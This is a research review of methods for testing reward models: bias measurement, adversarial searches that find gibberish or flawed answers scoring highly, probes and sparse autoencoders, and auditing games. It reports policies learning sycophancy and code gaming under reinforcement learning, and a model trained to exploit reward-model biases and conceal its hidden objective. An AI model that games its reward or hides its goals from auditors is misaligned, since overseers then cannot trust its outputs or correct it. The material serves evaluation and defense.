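| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2 → 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 → 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

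The length bias has reversed in newer reward models. DeBERTa does no better than chance on the short answers and does well only when the correct answer is longer. The newer models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for length, penalize length enough to score wrong answers above right ones. The long versions came from a single rewrite by an 8-billion-parameter model, so clumsy or mistaken additions may account for part of the drop in accuracy.

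Overconfidence persists in all five models and is worse in the newer ones. When both answers were wrong, the ideal choice was the one that admitted doubt. Skywork's Llama model chose it less than 1% of the time on math questions, so a policy trained on its scores would learn to state guesses as facts.

All five models also show sycophancy, although three of the newer ones do considerably better than DeBERTa. Some of the measured effect may be confusion instead of deference. When the user suggested the correct answer, Skywork's Llama model chose it only 89% of the time, even though it had answered all of those questions correctly without a suggestion. Evaluators who test for sycophancy should therefore always include correct suggestions as a control.

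Fein and colleagues also found that the order of options in a question changes the results. When the options were listed in a sentence, the newer models did better with the correct option first, and DeBERTa did better with the correct option last. For Skywork's Llama model, the gap was 24 points on math questions but at most about 3 points on three other question sets, so a test on one subject can miss the effect.

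The evidence for their fifth bias, a preference for the style of particular language models, is weaker. The researchers measured how likely each answer was under one language model compared with several others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. The researchers did not edit the answers in this test, so differences in quality could explain part of the relationship.

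All five biases remain in the best reward models tested, but some are easier to reduce than others. Removing a simple signal from the network's internal state reduced the effects of length, expressed doubt and, in several models, position. This worked less well for sycophancy, because it also made some reward models less likely to agree with users who were right. Fein and colleagues expect the bias toward model style to be hard to reduce this way too. Most of their tests use questions with checkable answers, so the size of these biases in advice or creative writing is less certain.

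### OpenAI's goblins

All the tests so far began with someone naming a feature, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a bias that nobody had named. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after GPT-5.1 had launched. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

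ChatGPT mentioned goblins more often with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the mentions were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. Its instructions were to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest.

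OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to favor the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. That figure counts datasets, so it does not measure how large the advantage was.

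OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI's explanation is that reinforcement learning made the words more common, some of the resulting answers became examples for later training, and the next model became more likely to use them. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Investigators also found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

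OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy option, but it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

An evaluator could easily have run a controlled edit by taking a few hundred playful answers, replacing "a little goblin" with "a little glitch", and scoring both versions with the Nerdy reward. But before GPT-5.1 came out, no one had a reason to test "goblin" rather than any of thousands of other words. The test could realistically have helped from November, when OpenAI had the word on a list but had not yet traced it to a reward. If the goblin versions had scored higher, OpenAI might have stopped the habit before GPT-5.4.

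Even that is uncertain, because OpenAI's audit compared naturally occurring outputs. Those with goblins may have been more playful, which the reward was meant to encourage. If so, swapping the word would have changed the score little and the reward would have passed the test, while training still spread goblins along with playfulness. The same thing happened in Hahm and colleagues' experiments on alignment tampering, where reward models that did not favor the word "AI" still selected answers that contained it.

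### Only the biases on the list

Published lists of biases would not have helped OpenAI either. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on rewritten answers for seven features, including an authoritative tone, sentiment and concreteness. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five, including length and exclamation marks, and acknowledges that its method may not extend to others. Passing such tests shows that a reward model lacks the named biases on the prompts used, but provides no evidence about features that nobody thought to edit.

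Developers can find more biases to test for in complaints about earlier models, odd phrases that labelers notice and words that become more common during training. They can also ask a language model to suggest some. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's choices on 50 pairs of answers, tested the explanations with edits and identified six possible biases, all more specific than "length" or "confidence".

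## Searching for bad answers that the reward model scores highly

Evaluators can also look for errors without first choosing a feature to test, by collecting answers that the reward model scores highly and having a judge pick out the bad ones. The simplest way to collect answers is to sample from the policy, but this misses rare errors that optimization would find.

### Why random samples are not enough

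A failure here is a bad answer that the reward model scores above every acceptable answer to the same prompt. If evaluators read 3,000 random answers, each to a different prompt, and find no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, they would find none only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

A failure rate of 0.1% per answer is too high for heavy optimization. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one failure. Whenever it does, best-of-1,000 sampling returns a failure, because failures outscore every acceptable answer in the batch.

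Reinforcement learning can amplify even rarer failures. If failures have a 0.69-point advantage over all other answers, training at β = 0.05 multiplies their odds by about a million, so a failure rate of one in a million becomes about one in two. Evaluators would have to read about 3 million random answers without finding a failure to rule out a one-in-a-million failure rate.

The 63% figure also holds only if every prompt has the same failure rate. If failures made up 10% of the answers to one prompt in a hundred and never occurred elsewhere, the average rate would still be 0.1%. Best-of-1,000 would then fail on only 1% of prompts, but it would fail on those almost every time. Evaluators can tell the two cases apart by sampling many answers to each prompt.

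In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from a small sample of queries to a much larger set. They studied harmful outputs from language models, not reward-model errors. They estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful output, then used the ten riskiest queries to predict the risk in the larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This extends a random test a hundredfold, still well short of a millionfold increase in odds.

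### Search, judge, count

Red-teaming a reward model means searching for its failures. A program writes answers and adjusts its writing to raise the scores the reward model gives them. An independent judge then compares each high-scoring answer with an ordinary answer to the same prompt. The search succeeds on that prompt if the reward model scores the program's answer above the ordinary one but the judge prefers the ordinary one. Evaluators report the share of prompts on which the search succeeds.

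A search that only tried to raise the reward model's score would often find good answers, so it also needs a way to target bad ones. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to do this. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write answers that the target reward model scores above average and the second scores as low as possible. Strong disagreement between the two models was a useful sign of poor quality in these answers. It correlated at −0.70 with a gold reward model's scores, compared with −0.05 among ordinary answers.

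The researchers attacked three reward models that had done very well on the first RewardBench. Human judges evaluated 50 answers per method for each reward model, and two language models evaluated answers to 128 prompts. For comparison, the last column gives results for policies trained on the reward in the ordinary way, but for three times as long as the training that gave the best performance.

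| Target | Adv-RM success, human judges (%) | Same, DeepSeek-R1 as judge (%) | Same, Llama 405B as judge (%) | Overlong ordinary training, human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 99 | 20 |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 | 24 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 | 18 |

Larger reward models were not much harder to exploit, and each model had a different weakness. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest Nemotron model gave them to answers without punctuation. Bad answers that scored highly on one Nemotron model did not score highly on the other.

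The measured success rate depends on the judge as well as the search. On the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, the rate was 24% when Llama 405B judged the answers and 83% when people did. An evaluator who relied on Llama 405B might have concluded that the reward model was fairly robust. The successes also vary in seriousness, since the judge only has to find the answer worse than an ordinary one, and the fault can be anything from missing punctuation to nonsense.

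In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) start with a policy trained on reversed preference labels, so that the answers stay bad while the target reward model steers their wording toward higher scores. Their method, REFORM, also steers a well-behaved policy toward good answers that the reward model underrates. They tested it on reward models built on Mistral 7B and trained on two preference datasets about safety.

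REFORM found underrated good answers more often than either random edits or a language model asked to vary named attributes. It had no clear advantage over these simpler methods in finding overrated bad answers, which are more dangerous. A wider search found more of them, but the text became less readable.

### Meaningless text with high scores

A search can also produce unreadable text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2. Their search needed only the reward model's scores, not its weights, and produced strings of code fragments, punctuation and words from several languages.

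They generated eight strings for each of 100 prompts and compared each string's score with that of GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. With one version of the search, all 800 strings outscored GPT-5's answers, averaging 43.8 compared with 17.5. With another, 97.6% did. The two versions also succeeded 93% and 98% of the time, respectively, against a Qwen-based reward model in the same series.

Random strings averaged −3.4 and none beat GPT-5's answer, so the reward model does not score all nonsense highly. Even in the more successful search, only 1.1% of strings outscored GPT-5's answer before training. When the researchers cut the strings from the less successful version to seven-eighths of their length, the average score fell from above 30 to about 7, so an evaluator who tested only shorter strings would have missed the problem.

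### When the policy and the reward model fail together

Reward-model errors are most dangerous when the policy already tends to write the answers that the reward model overrates. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) search for such cases in safety. Their system writes harmful requests under plausible pretexts, along with a harmful and a safe answer to each. It then checks whether the policy complies and whether the reward model overrates harmful answers. If only the policy fails, the reward model can still correct it in training, but if both fail, training reinforces the harmful behavior.

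The search targeted a Qwen policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a Skywork reward model with 4 billion. It ran until it found 4,000 failures, with a limit of 15,000 attempts. Of the attempts, 63.5% exposed a failure, but that rate includes failures of the policy, the reward model or both, so it does not measure the reward model's weakness alone.

A language model judged the policy's answers. Liang and colleagues checked its verdicts against the judgments of three security researchers on 100 examples. All three agreed with every "safe" verdict, and they agreed with 96% of the "unsafe" ones.

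### Retraining on the finds

Developers can add the bad answers they find to the preference data as losing answers and retrain the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues did this with about 1,000 such answers for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. After two rounds of searching and retraining, their search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In a simulated setting with a gold reward model, the policy's best score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that its score began to fall later in training. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

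Retraining a reward model on pairs found by such a search can make it less accurate on ordinary pairs, depending on the training method. Pathmanathan and Huang trained a reward model from scratch on the original data plus about 10% more pairs from their search. Its accuracy on 512 ordinary test pairs fell from 68.8% to 67.0%, which is within the margin of error. When they fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new pairs alone, accuracy fell to 51.5%, about the same as guessing. Best-of-16 and PPO produced slightly less harmful answers with the reward model trained from scratch, and the answers were about as readable as before.

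Liang and colleagues retrained the reward model, then used it to train the policy. The policy's share of safe answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 75% to 95%. Part of the gain seems to come from fixing the reward model, since retraining both models on 2,000 examples from the search brought the share to 91%, while retraining only the policy on 3,000 examples, with the original reward model, brought it to 86%. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 7% to 10%. A second search on the retrained system succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%.

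Retraining can leave serious flaws that the search could not detect. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied Adv-RM to a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters and measured sycophancy and code gaming (passing the visible tests without solving the problem).

| Policy | Sycophancy (%) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|
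| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 3.8 |
| After PPO | 67.6 | 56.9 |
| After PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8 | 43.7 |
| After training with Adv-RM's retrained reward model | 47.6 | 36.4 |

Adv-RM reduced the damage, but much of it remained. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that the two reward models share. If both score flattery too highly, their scores for flattering answers don't differ much, so nothing directs the search toward those answers. The comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method, but Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation.

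### Whether a policy would reach these answers

Many of the bad answers found this way look too strange to matter. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that best-of-N and the KL penalty both keep outputs close to what the starting policy produces, so the score a reward model gives to nonsense has no effect if that policy never produces any.

We can use the KL-penalized objective to check when this argument works. If the reference policy produces a certain kind of answer with probability p, the penalty for always producing it is at least β · (−log p). Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers flatter the user. At β = 0.05, the penalty for always flattering is 0.05 × 4.6, or 0.23 points, so training favors this if the reward model overrates flattery by much more than that.

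Now suppose a meaningless string has 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), each a hundred times less likely than in ordinary text. A policy that always wrote such strings would incur a KL penalty of about 470 points, far more than the 26 points by which Zhang and colleagues' best strings beat GPT-5's answers. Their search had no such penalty, and it altered the policy's output before the reward model scored it. Their result shows that the reward model can be badly wrong, but it is not evidence that ordinary training would find those strings.

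Readable failures are much easier to reach. Beigi and colleagues estimated how many of the policy's outputs became high-scoring exploits during ordinary reinforcement learning runs. The share reached 26% in the sycophancy task, 40% in a task that tested length bias and 42% in the coding task. These estimates depend on a detector that the researchers trained. The table above gives more direct evidence. Sycophancy and code gaming both rose well above their starting levels, even with a KL penalty.

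Ordinary training that ran too long also produced failures in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, and people confirmed 18% to 24% of them. Many may have been mild, because the researchers note that policies trained this way often wrote good answers with quirks such as excessive formatting.

Training a reward model to resist strange inputs may help even if the policy never writes them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models to resist misspellings, swapped words and irrelevant sentences. Policies trained on these reward models stayed closer to the reference policy. In one comparison, a language-model judge preferred their answers 46% of the time and answers from policies trained on an ordinary reward model 43%; the rest were ties. The difference is small, and the extra training may have helped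 for reasons unrelated to these edits.

Evaluators can use the penalty calculation to decide which high-scoring bad answers are urgent. They estimate how often the reference policy makes the same kind of mistake, then compare the KL penalty for always making it with the score advantage. A mistake whose penalty exceeds its score advantage still matters if the developer plans to train without a KL penalty or to use the reward model to rank text written by outsiders, who may be trying to fool it.

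### What counts as a pass

It is unrealistic to require that a reward model have no failures, because a large enough search finds failures even in models trained to resist it. Tamber and colleagues took 100 RewardBench 2 prompts for which all their reward models had ranked the answers correctly, and edited the wrong answers until they outscored the right one. Each search scored up to 256 versions at a time for up to 512 steps. The table compares an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model with one trained against several kinds of attack.

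| Kind of edit | Ordinary reward model: success (%) | Average steps | Trained against attacks: success (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and moved or repeated words | 93.3 | 98 | 62.7 | 276 |
| Swaps chosen using the reward model's weights | 95.3 | 94 | 64.7 | 272 |
| Plausible word swaps | 99.3 | 49 | 97.0 | 83 |

Attacks succeeded nearly as often on the second reward model as on the first, but most attacks on the second took almost three times as many steps. A test report should therefore state the search budget and how much work each success took. Too small a budget can make a defense look stronger than it is. In a related test on a document-retrieval model, Tamber and colleagues found that a smaller search made the benefit of defensive training look much larger. A sensible minimum is to score as many answers as the planned training run will, since otherwise training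 will search more extensively than the test did.

Attackers should also use methods that the reward model was not trained to resist. Training against swaps chosen using the model's weights cut that attack's success rate from 95% to 68%, but plausible word swaps still worked 97% of the time. Finding plausible word swaps requires only the model's scores, so keeping the weights secret offers little protection. A larger reward model is not necessarily safer. Among three sizes of Skywork's reward model, the one with 3 billion parameters was generally harder to fool than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

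A search may turn up a thousand bad answers that all expose the same flaw. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 such answers to the training data made the resulting policy worse, and they suspect the answers were too similar. Liang and colleagues limit how much any one theme can dominate their search. Evaluators should group the bad answers they find by type and report each type separately. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking and found severe failures concentrated in particular subcategories.

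After retraining, evaluators have to search again, because the reward model may have learned to reject only the bad answers they already found. Repeating the same kind of search is still a weak test, as shown by the sycophancy that remained after Adv-RM training. It is better to reserve one search method for the final test, much as developers hold out preference pairs.

A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence than one that finds a failure. Once a judge has confirmed a failure, anyone can score the answer again and see that the flaw exists. A search that finds nothing may have been too short, started in the wrong place or used a judge that misses the same errors as the reward model. It also gives no upper limit on the failure rate, because the answers it tests are not a random sample of the policy's outputs. Evaluators should therefore report an upper limit from a random sample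 alongside the search result.

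## Looking inside the reward model

Besides searching for bad answers, evaluators with access to the network itself can examine how it computes a score and which training pairs shaped that computation. This can reveal biases that nobody thought to test for. It can also reveal patterns that don't affect the score, so much of the work is distinguishing those patterns from biases that do.

### Scoring every one-word answer

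The simplest inspection uses only the reward model's scores, on answers short enough for evaluators to try them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. That came to about 128,000 answers for each model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built on Google's Gemma 2. The reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and nine ranked in the top twenty on the first RewardBench.

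This ranks every one-token answer to the prompt, so the best and worst are known exactly. The smallest of the ten models gave its highest scores, up to 4.6, to forms of "love", "felicity" and "wonder". Slurs and words for violence scored lowest, at around −9.6. But "pathologist" was also near the bottom at −9.25, the same score as "blacks".

The ten models ranked the tokens quite differently, even when they came from the same developer, and tended to overvalue common tokens. Christian and colleagues also found systematically low scores for references to certain groups, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". They suspect this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. If most training answers that mention a group are insults, and labelers rightly reject them, the group's name comes to predict rejection.

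The method can't go much beyond one token, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a search guided by the network's gradients and found similar biases, though such a search can miss the true extremes. One-word answers are also unlike most products' output, so a low score for "Jews" as the greatest thing ever does not establish that the reward model would underrate a good essay on Jewish history. The low score is still a reason for evaluators to run a controlled edit, swapping the group named in ordinary answers and comparing the scores.

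### Values inherited from the base model

One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its top scores to forms of "Love", and the Llama model gave its top scores to forms of "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this difference.

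The researchers used 263 words that experts had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. They put 54 versions of the question to the same ten reward models, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did when asked for the best thing, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

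The difference existed before any preference training. When the researchers asked the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same questions, the probabilities the models gave the two groups of words differed in the same way.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. As with the implicit reward in direct preference optimization, one model can be treated as the result of training the other on a reward proportional to log(q/p), where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models give an answer. The raw ratio exaggerates tokens that neither model would write. If a token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, log(q/p) is 6.9, but if it rises from 10% to 40%, log(q/p) is only 1.4. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the ratio by the average probability:

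½(p + q) · log(q/p)

In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest value and "Love" the second lowest among about 85,500 shared tokens. "Freedom" also had a higher value than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

To see whether preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models on the two small language models, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs from Skywork's collection, the difference shrank for the first third of training and then persisted. A second collection, tested with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, gave similar results at similar sizes. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to overcome much of the difference.

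Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Gemma and Llama even after training on 100,000 pairs. Two published reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

These results show a case where preference data leaves the reward undetermined. Few labelers compare an answer about freedom with an otherwise equal one about love, so the reward model's ranking of the two depends on the biases of its base model. Held-out pairs from the same dataset rarely test such a choice either. A developer can check for this problem by training a second reward model on the same data but from a different base model. If the two reward models rank a pair of answers in opposite orders and the designers prefer one of the answers, at least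 one of the models is wrong.

### Fitting a linear probe

As a network reads an answer, each layer represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read one feature from that list. To fit a probe for flattery, evaluators collect answers with and without flattery, run them through the reward model, and record the activations h at one layer, often at the last token. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

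P(flattery) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[w · h + b]))

matches the labels as closely as possible. Here w · h means each activation times its weight, added up. The reward model itself doesn't change. Evaluators then measure the probe's accuracy on answers to prompts that they held out. Edited pairs make the best training material, because if the flattering answers are also longer, the probe may learn to detect length.

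An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about flattery, but the score may not depend on that information. A network built from a language model represents many things that were needed to predict text but don't affect the reward model's score. Suppose the last layer had only two numbers, one for correctness and one for flattery, with values of 3 and 4 for a given answer. One reward model uses only the first number and scores the answer 3. Another adds half the second number and scores it 5. A flattery probe works equally well on both, but only the second rewards flattery.

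### What a probe result has to predict

Two tests can link a probe's reading to the score. In the first, evaluators add flattery to new answers through controlled edits and check the prediction that scores will rise most where the probe's reading rises most. In the second, they alter the feature inside the network and check whether the score changes as predicted. In the example above, setting the flattery number to zero should leave the first reward model's score at 3 and cut the second's from 5 to 3.

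At the last layer of a fitted reward model, evaluators can calculate this prediction exactly, because the score is a weighted sum u · h plus a constant. If w has length 1, removing the probe's direction from the activations changes the score by

−(u · w)(w · h)

If u · w is zero, the score doesn't depend on that direction, however accurate the probe is. At an earlier layer, evaluators have to make the change and run the remaining layers. Fein and colleagues reduced several of the biases they had measured by removing features this way.

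The change should be no larger than the one that real edits cause, since a network can behave erratically on activations that no text produces. Evaluators should also make an equally large change in a random direction. If the score moves just as much, the effect is not specific to the probe's flattery direction.

A probe with good held-out accuracy can also make systematic mistakes. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) tested a probe that detects high-stakes conversations. On standard test sets, it ranked a high-stakes conversation above an ordinary one about 91% of the time. They had GPT-5 write conversations to trigger false alarms, with feedback after each batch. GPT-5 succeeded 20% of the time in the first batch and 88% in the second half of the run, with conversations such as a request for a government briefing on a financial crisis, clearly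 labeled as a class exercise. This probe did not read a reward model, but a probe for flattery could make similar mistakes, so evaluators should search for its errors before relying on it.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe finds only the feature that evaluators choose to look for. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features without being told what they are. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

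z = TopK(W(x − b))
x̂ = Dz + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the constants b to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each one tends to represent something that recurs in the text, such as programming or insults. Researchers call these entries features.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM around such features. They trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, taken at the ends of sentences. For the version with 8 billion parameters, each list of 4,096 activations becomes 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active. They then discarded the upper half of the language model, froze the encoder and trained the rest on preference pairs. The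 score is

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … 

where wᵢ is the learned weight of feature i. Anyone can list the active features behind a score and see how much each one added or took away. This did not cost accuracy. SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for an ordinary Skywork reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

The arithmetic is exact, but the feature names are guesses that GPT-4o made after reading passages that activate each feature. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations". Its passages include advice never to request sensitive information by email, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", which has nothing to do with ethics. If the feature also responds to polite closing lines, a policy could earn reward by adding them.

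Zhang and colleagues tested one safety-related feature by multiplying its weight in the score. Scores for correct answers to RewardBench 2's safety questions rose, and other scores hardly changed. The rise was expected, since a larger weight must raise the score of any answer that activates the feature. The small change in other scores is informative because it shows that the feature was rarely active on those answers. The test did not alter the feature's activation or the answer's text, so it is weak evidence that the feature's label is correct.

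*SteerRM* (Sun and colleagues, 2026), described in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), provides a better test. It looks for autoencoder features that respond to Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, and suppresses them while an existing reward model scores answers. The test set, RM-Bench, has a short, a detailed and a formatted version of every answer. The researchers found the features using a separate set of pairs. On one Llama-based reward model, accuracy rose by 10.3 points where the wrong answer had the fancier style, fell by 5.5 points where the right answer did, and stayed about the same where the styles matched. This is what we would expect if those features were adding reward for style.

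*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) saves compute by leaving the language model unchanged and using a published autoencoder. It counts how often each feature is active on preferred and on rejected answers, then keeps the 128 features that most favor preferred answers and the 128 that most favor rejected ones. A small network scores each answer by how closely the model's activations match the directions of those 256 features. Trained on about 1,000 labeled examples, SparseRM did better than most ordinary reward models on tests of truthfulness and safety.

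This selection is based on correlation, so a feature for length would qualify if preferred answers were usually longer, whether or not length caused the preference. SparseRM narrows a score down to 256 directions, but unlike SARM, it does not give each one a fixed weight, because the small network can combine them in complicated ways. Developers who use either design still have to test what the features respond to.

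### Tracing a behavior to training pairs

Researchers can also trace a reward model's behavior back to the training data that produced it. Wang and colleagues do this with susceptibilities, which estimate how the model's loss on a test set would change if a given training pair had more weight.

Estimating a susceptibility involves randomly nudging the trained network's weights many times, while keeping it close to a good fit to the training data, and recording each version's loss on the training pair and on the test set. Suppose three versions have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the pair and 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 on the test set. The versions that fit the pair better do worse on the test set, so giving that pair more weight in training should make the test result worse. The susceptibility is minus the covariance between the test loss and the pair's loss, measured relative to the average training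 loss.

The researchers applied this to a Gemma reward model with 9 billion parameters, trained on Skywork's pairs. It was right on 87.6% of RM-Bench comparisons where the correct answer had the fancier style, but on only 42.4% where the wrong answer did. To reduce this dependence on style, they computed a new weight for each of 74,508 training pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose to 56.6% on the harder comparisons and fell to 73.6% on the easier ones.

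The correction also reduced accuracy on harmless requests that can sound dangerous, where the right response is to help. On the easier comparisons, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers suspected that the cause was pairs in which labelers had preferred a full answer to a short refusal, because a correction against length would tend to discount them. They found 2,112 such pairs in which the full answer was more than twice as long as the refusal. These pairs had an average new weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole collection, and 27% of them had negative weights, so the model trained on those with the labels reversed.

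To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues set the weights of those 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained. The 44-point drop shrank to 13 points, and the gain on the harder comparisons remained. This is good evidence that the pairs caused most of the side effect. The researchers did not trace the original bias toward style to any similar group of pairs. The new weights correlated only weakly with differences in length (−0.23), and correcting for length alone worked much worse.

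Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each correction then needed a full retraining run. The same weights raised accuracy on the harder comparisons by 16.0 and 13.6 points on Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters. On a Llama model, the gain was only 2.8 points. A developer who stays within one model family could therefore reuse the weights for several reward models instead of repeating the computation.

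### An audit with a known answer

In most audits nobody knows what there is to find, so a clean result is hard to interpret. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by giving a language model a hidden objective themselves. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit these biases and conceal that it did so. Four teams who had not been told the objective tried to discover it.

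Three teams succeeded, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that their success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed. The successful teams also used behavioral tests and interpretability tools, so the game can't show how far they would have got by inspecting the model's internals alone.

The teams were auditing a policy, and the biases it exploited were fictional. Their success is evidence that auditors can uncover what a policy has learned to pursue, which matters most when deciding whether to release it. Finding a flaw in a reward model before it is used for training is a different task. It is easier in one respect, because a reward model only outputs scores and has not been trained to deny anything under questioning. But real preference data contains no documents that spell out the resulting biases, so searching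 the data reveals less.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained model almost never confessed when questioned. Using a standard autoencoder, they found one feature that was active when the model exploited several unrelated biases, including adding needless decimal places and recommending movies. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text. The researchers already knew that the trained model exploited these biases when they recognized the feature's significance, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know.

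Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, learned more about the same model without examining its internals. Their method runs the original and retrained models on ordinary web text and finds the tokens whose scores as possible next words rose most after retraining. With typical settings, it takes the top 100 tokens at each of 30 positions in 1,000 texts, then lists the tokens that appear most often. The list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of chemical elements, and it pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. Running the method on Spanish or multilingual text added words for colors, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

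The list gives topics rather than rules. An auditor could not learn from "Kotlin" alone that the bias was against one particular feature of the language, and Kocher and colleagues already knew the biases when they matched tokens to them. Training on documents about the biases may also have left more obvious traces than ordinary training would. Still, a developer would need little compute to compare a policy before and after training against a reward model. Such a list might have shown a rise in "goblin" even if no one had thought to look for the word.

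A larger test suggests that training on documents makes audits easier. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviors in each of 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behavior 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. The gains came mostly from models trained on documents and largely disappeared for models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing.

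Internal tools helped less. On the document-trained models with weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Part of the problem was that the investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes had useful evidence from a tool but failed to draw the right conclusion. A stronger model or a human expert might do better with the same evidence.

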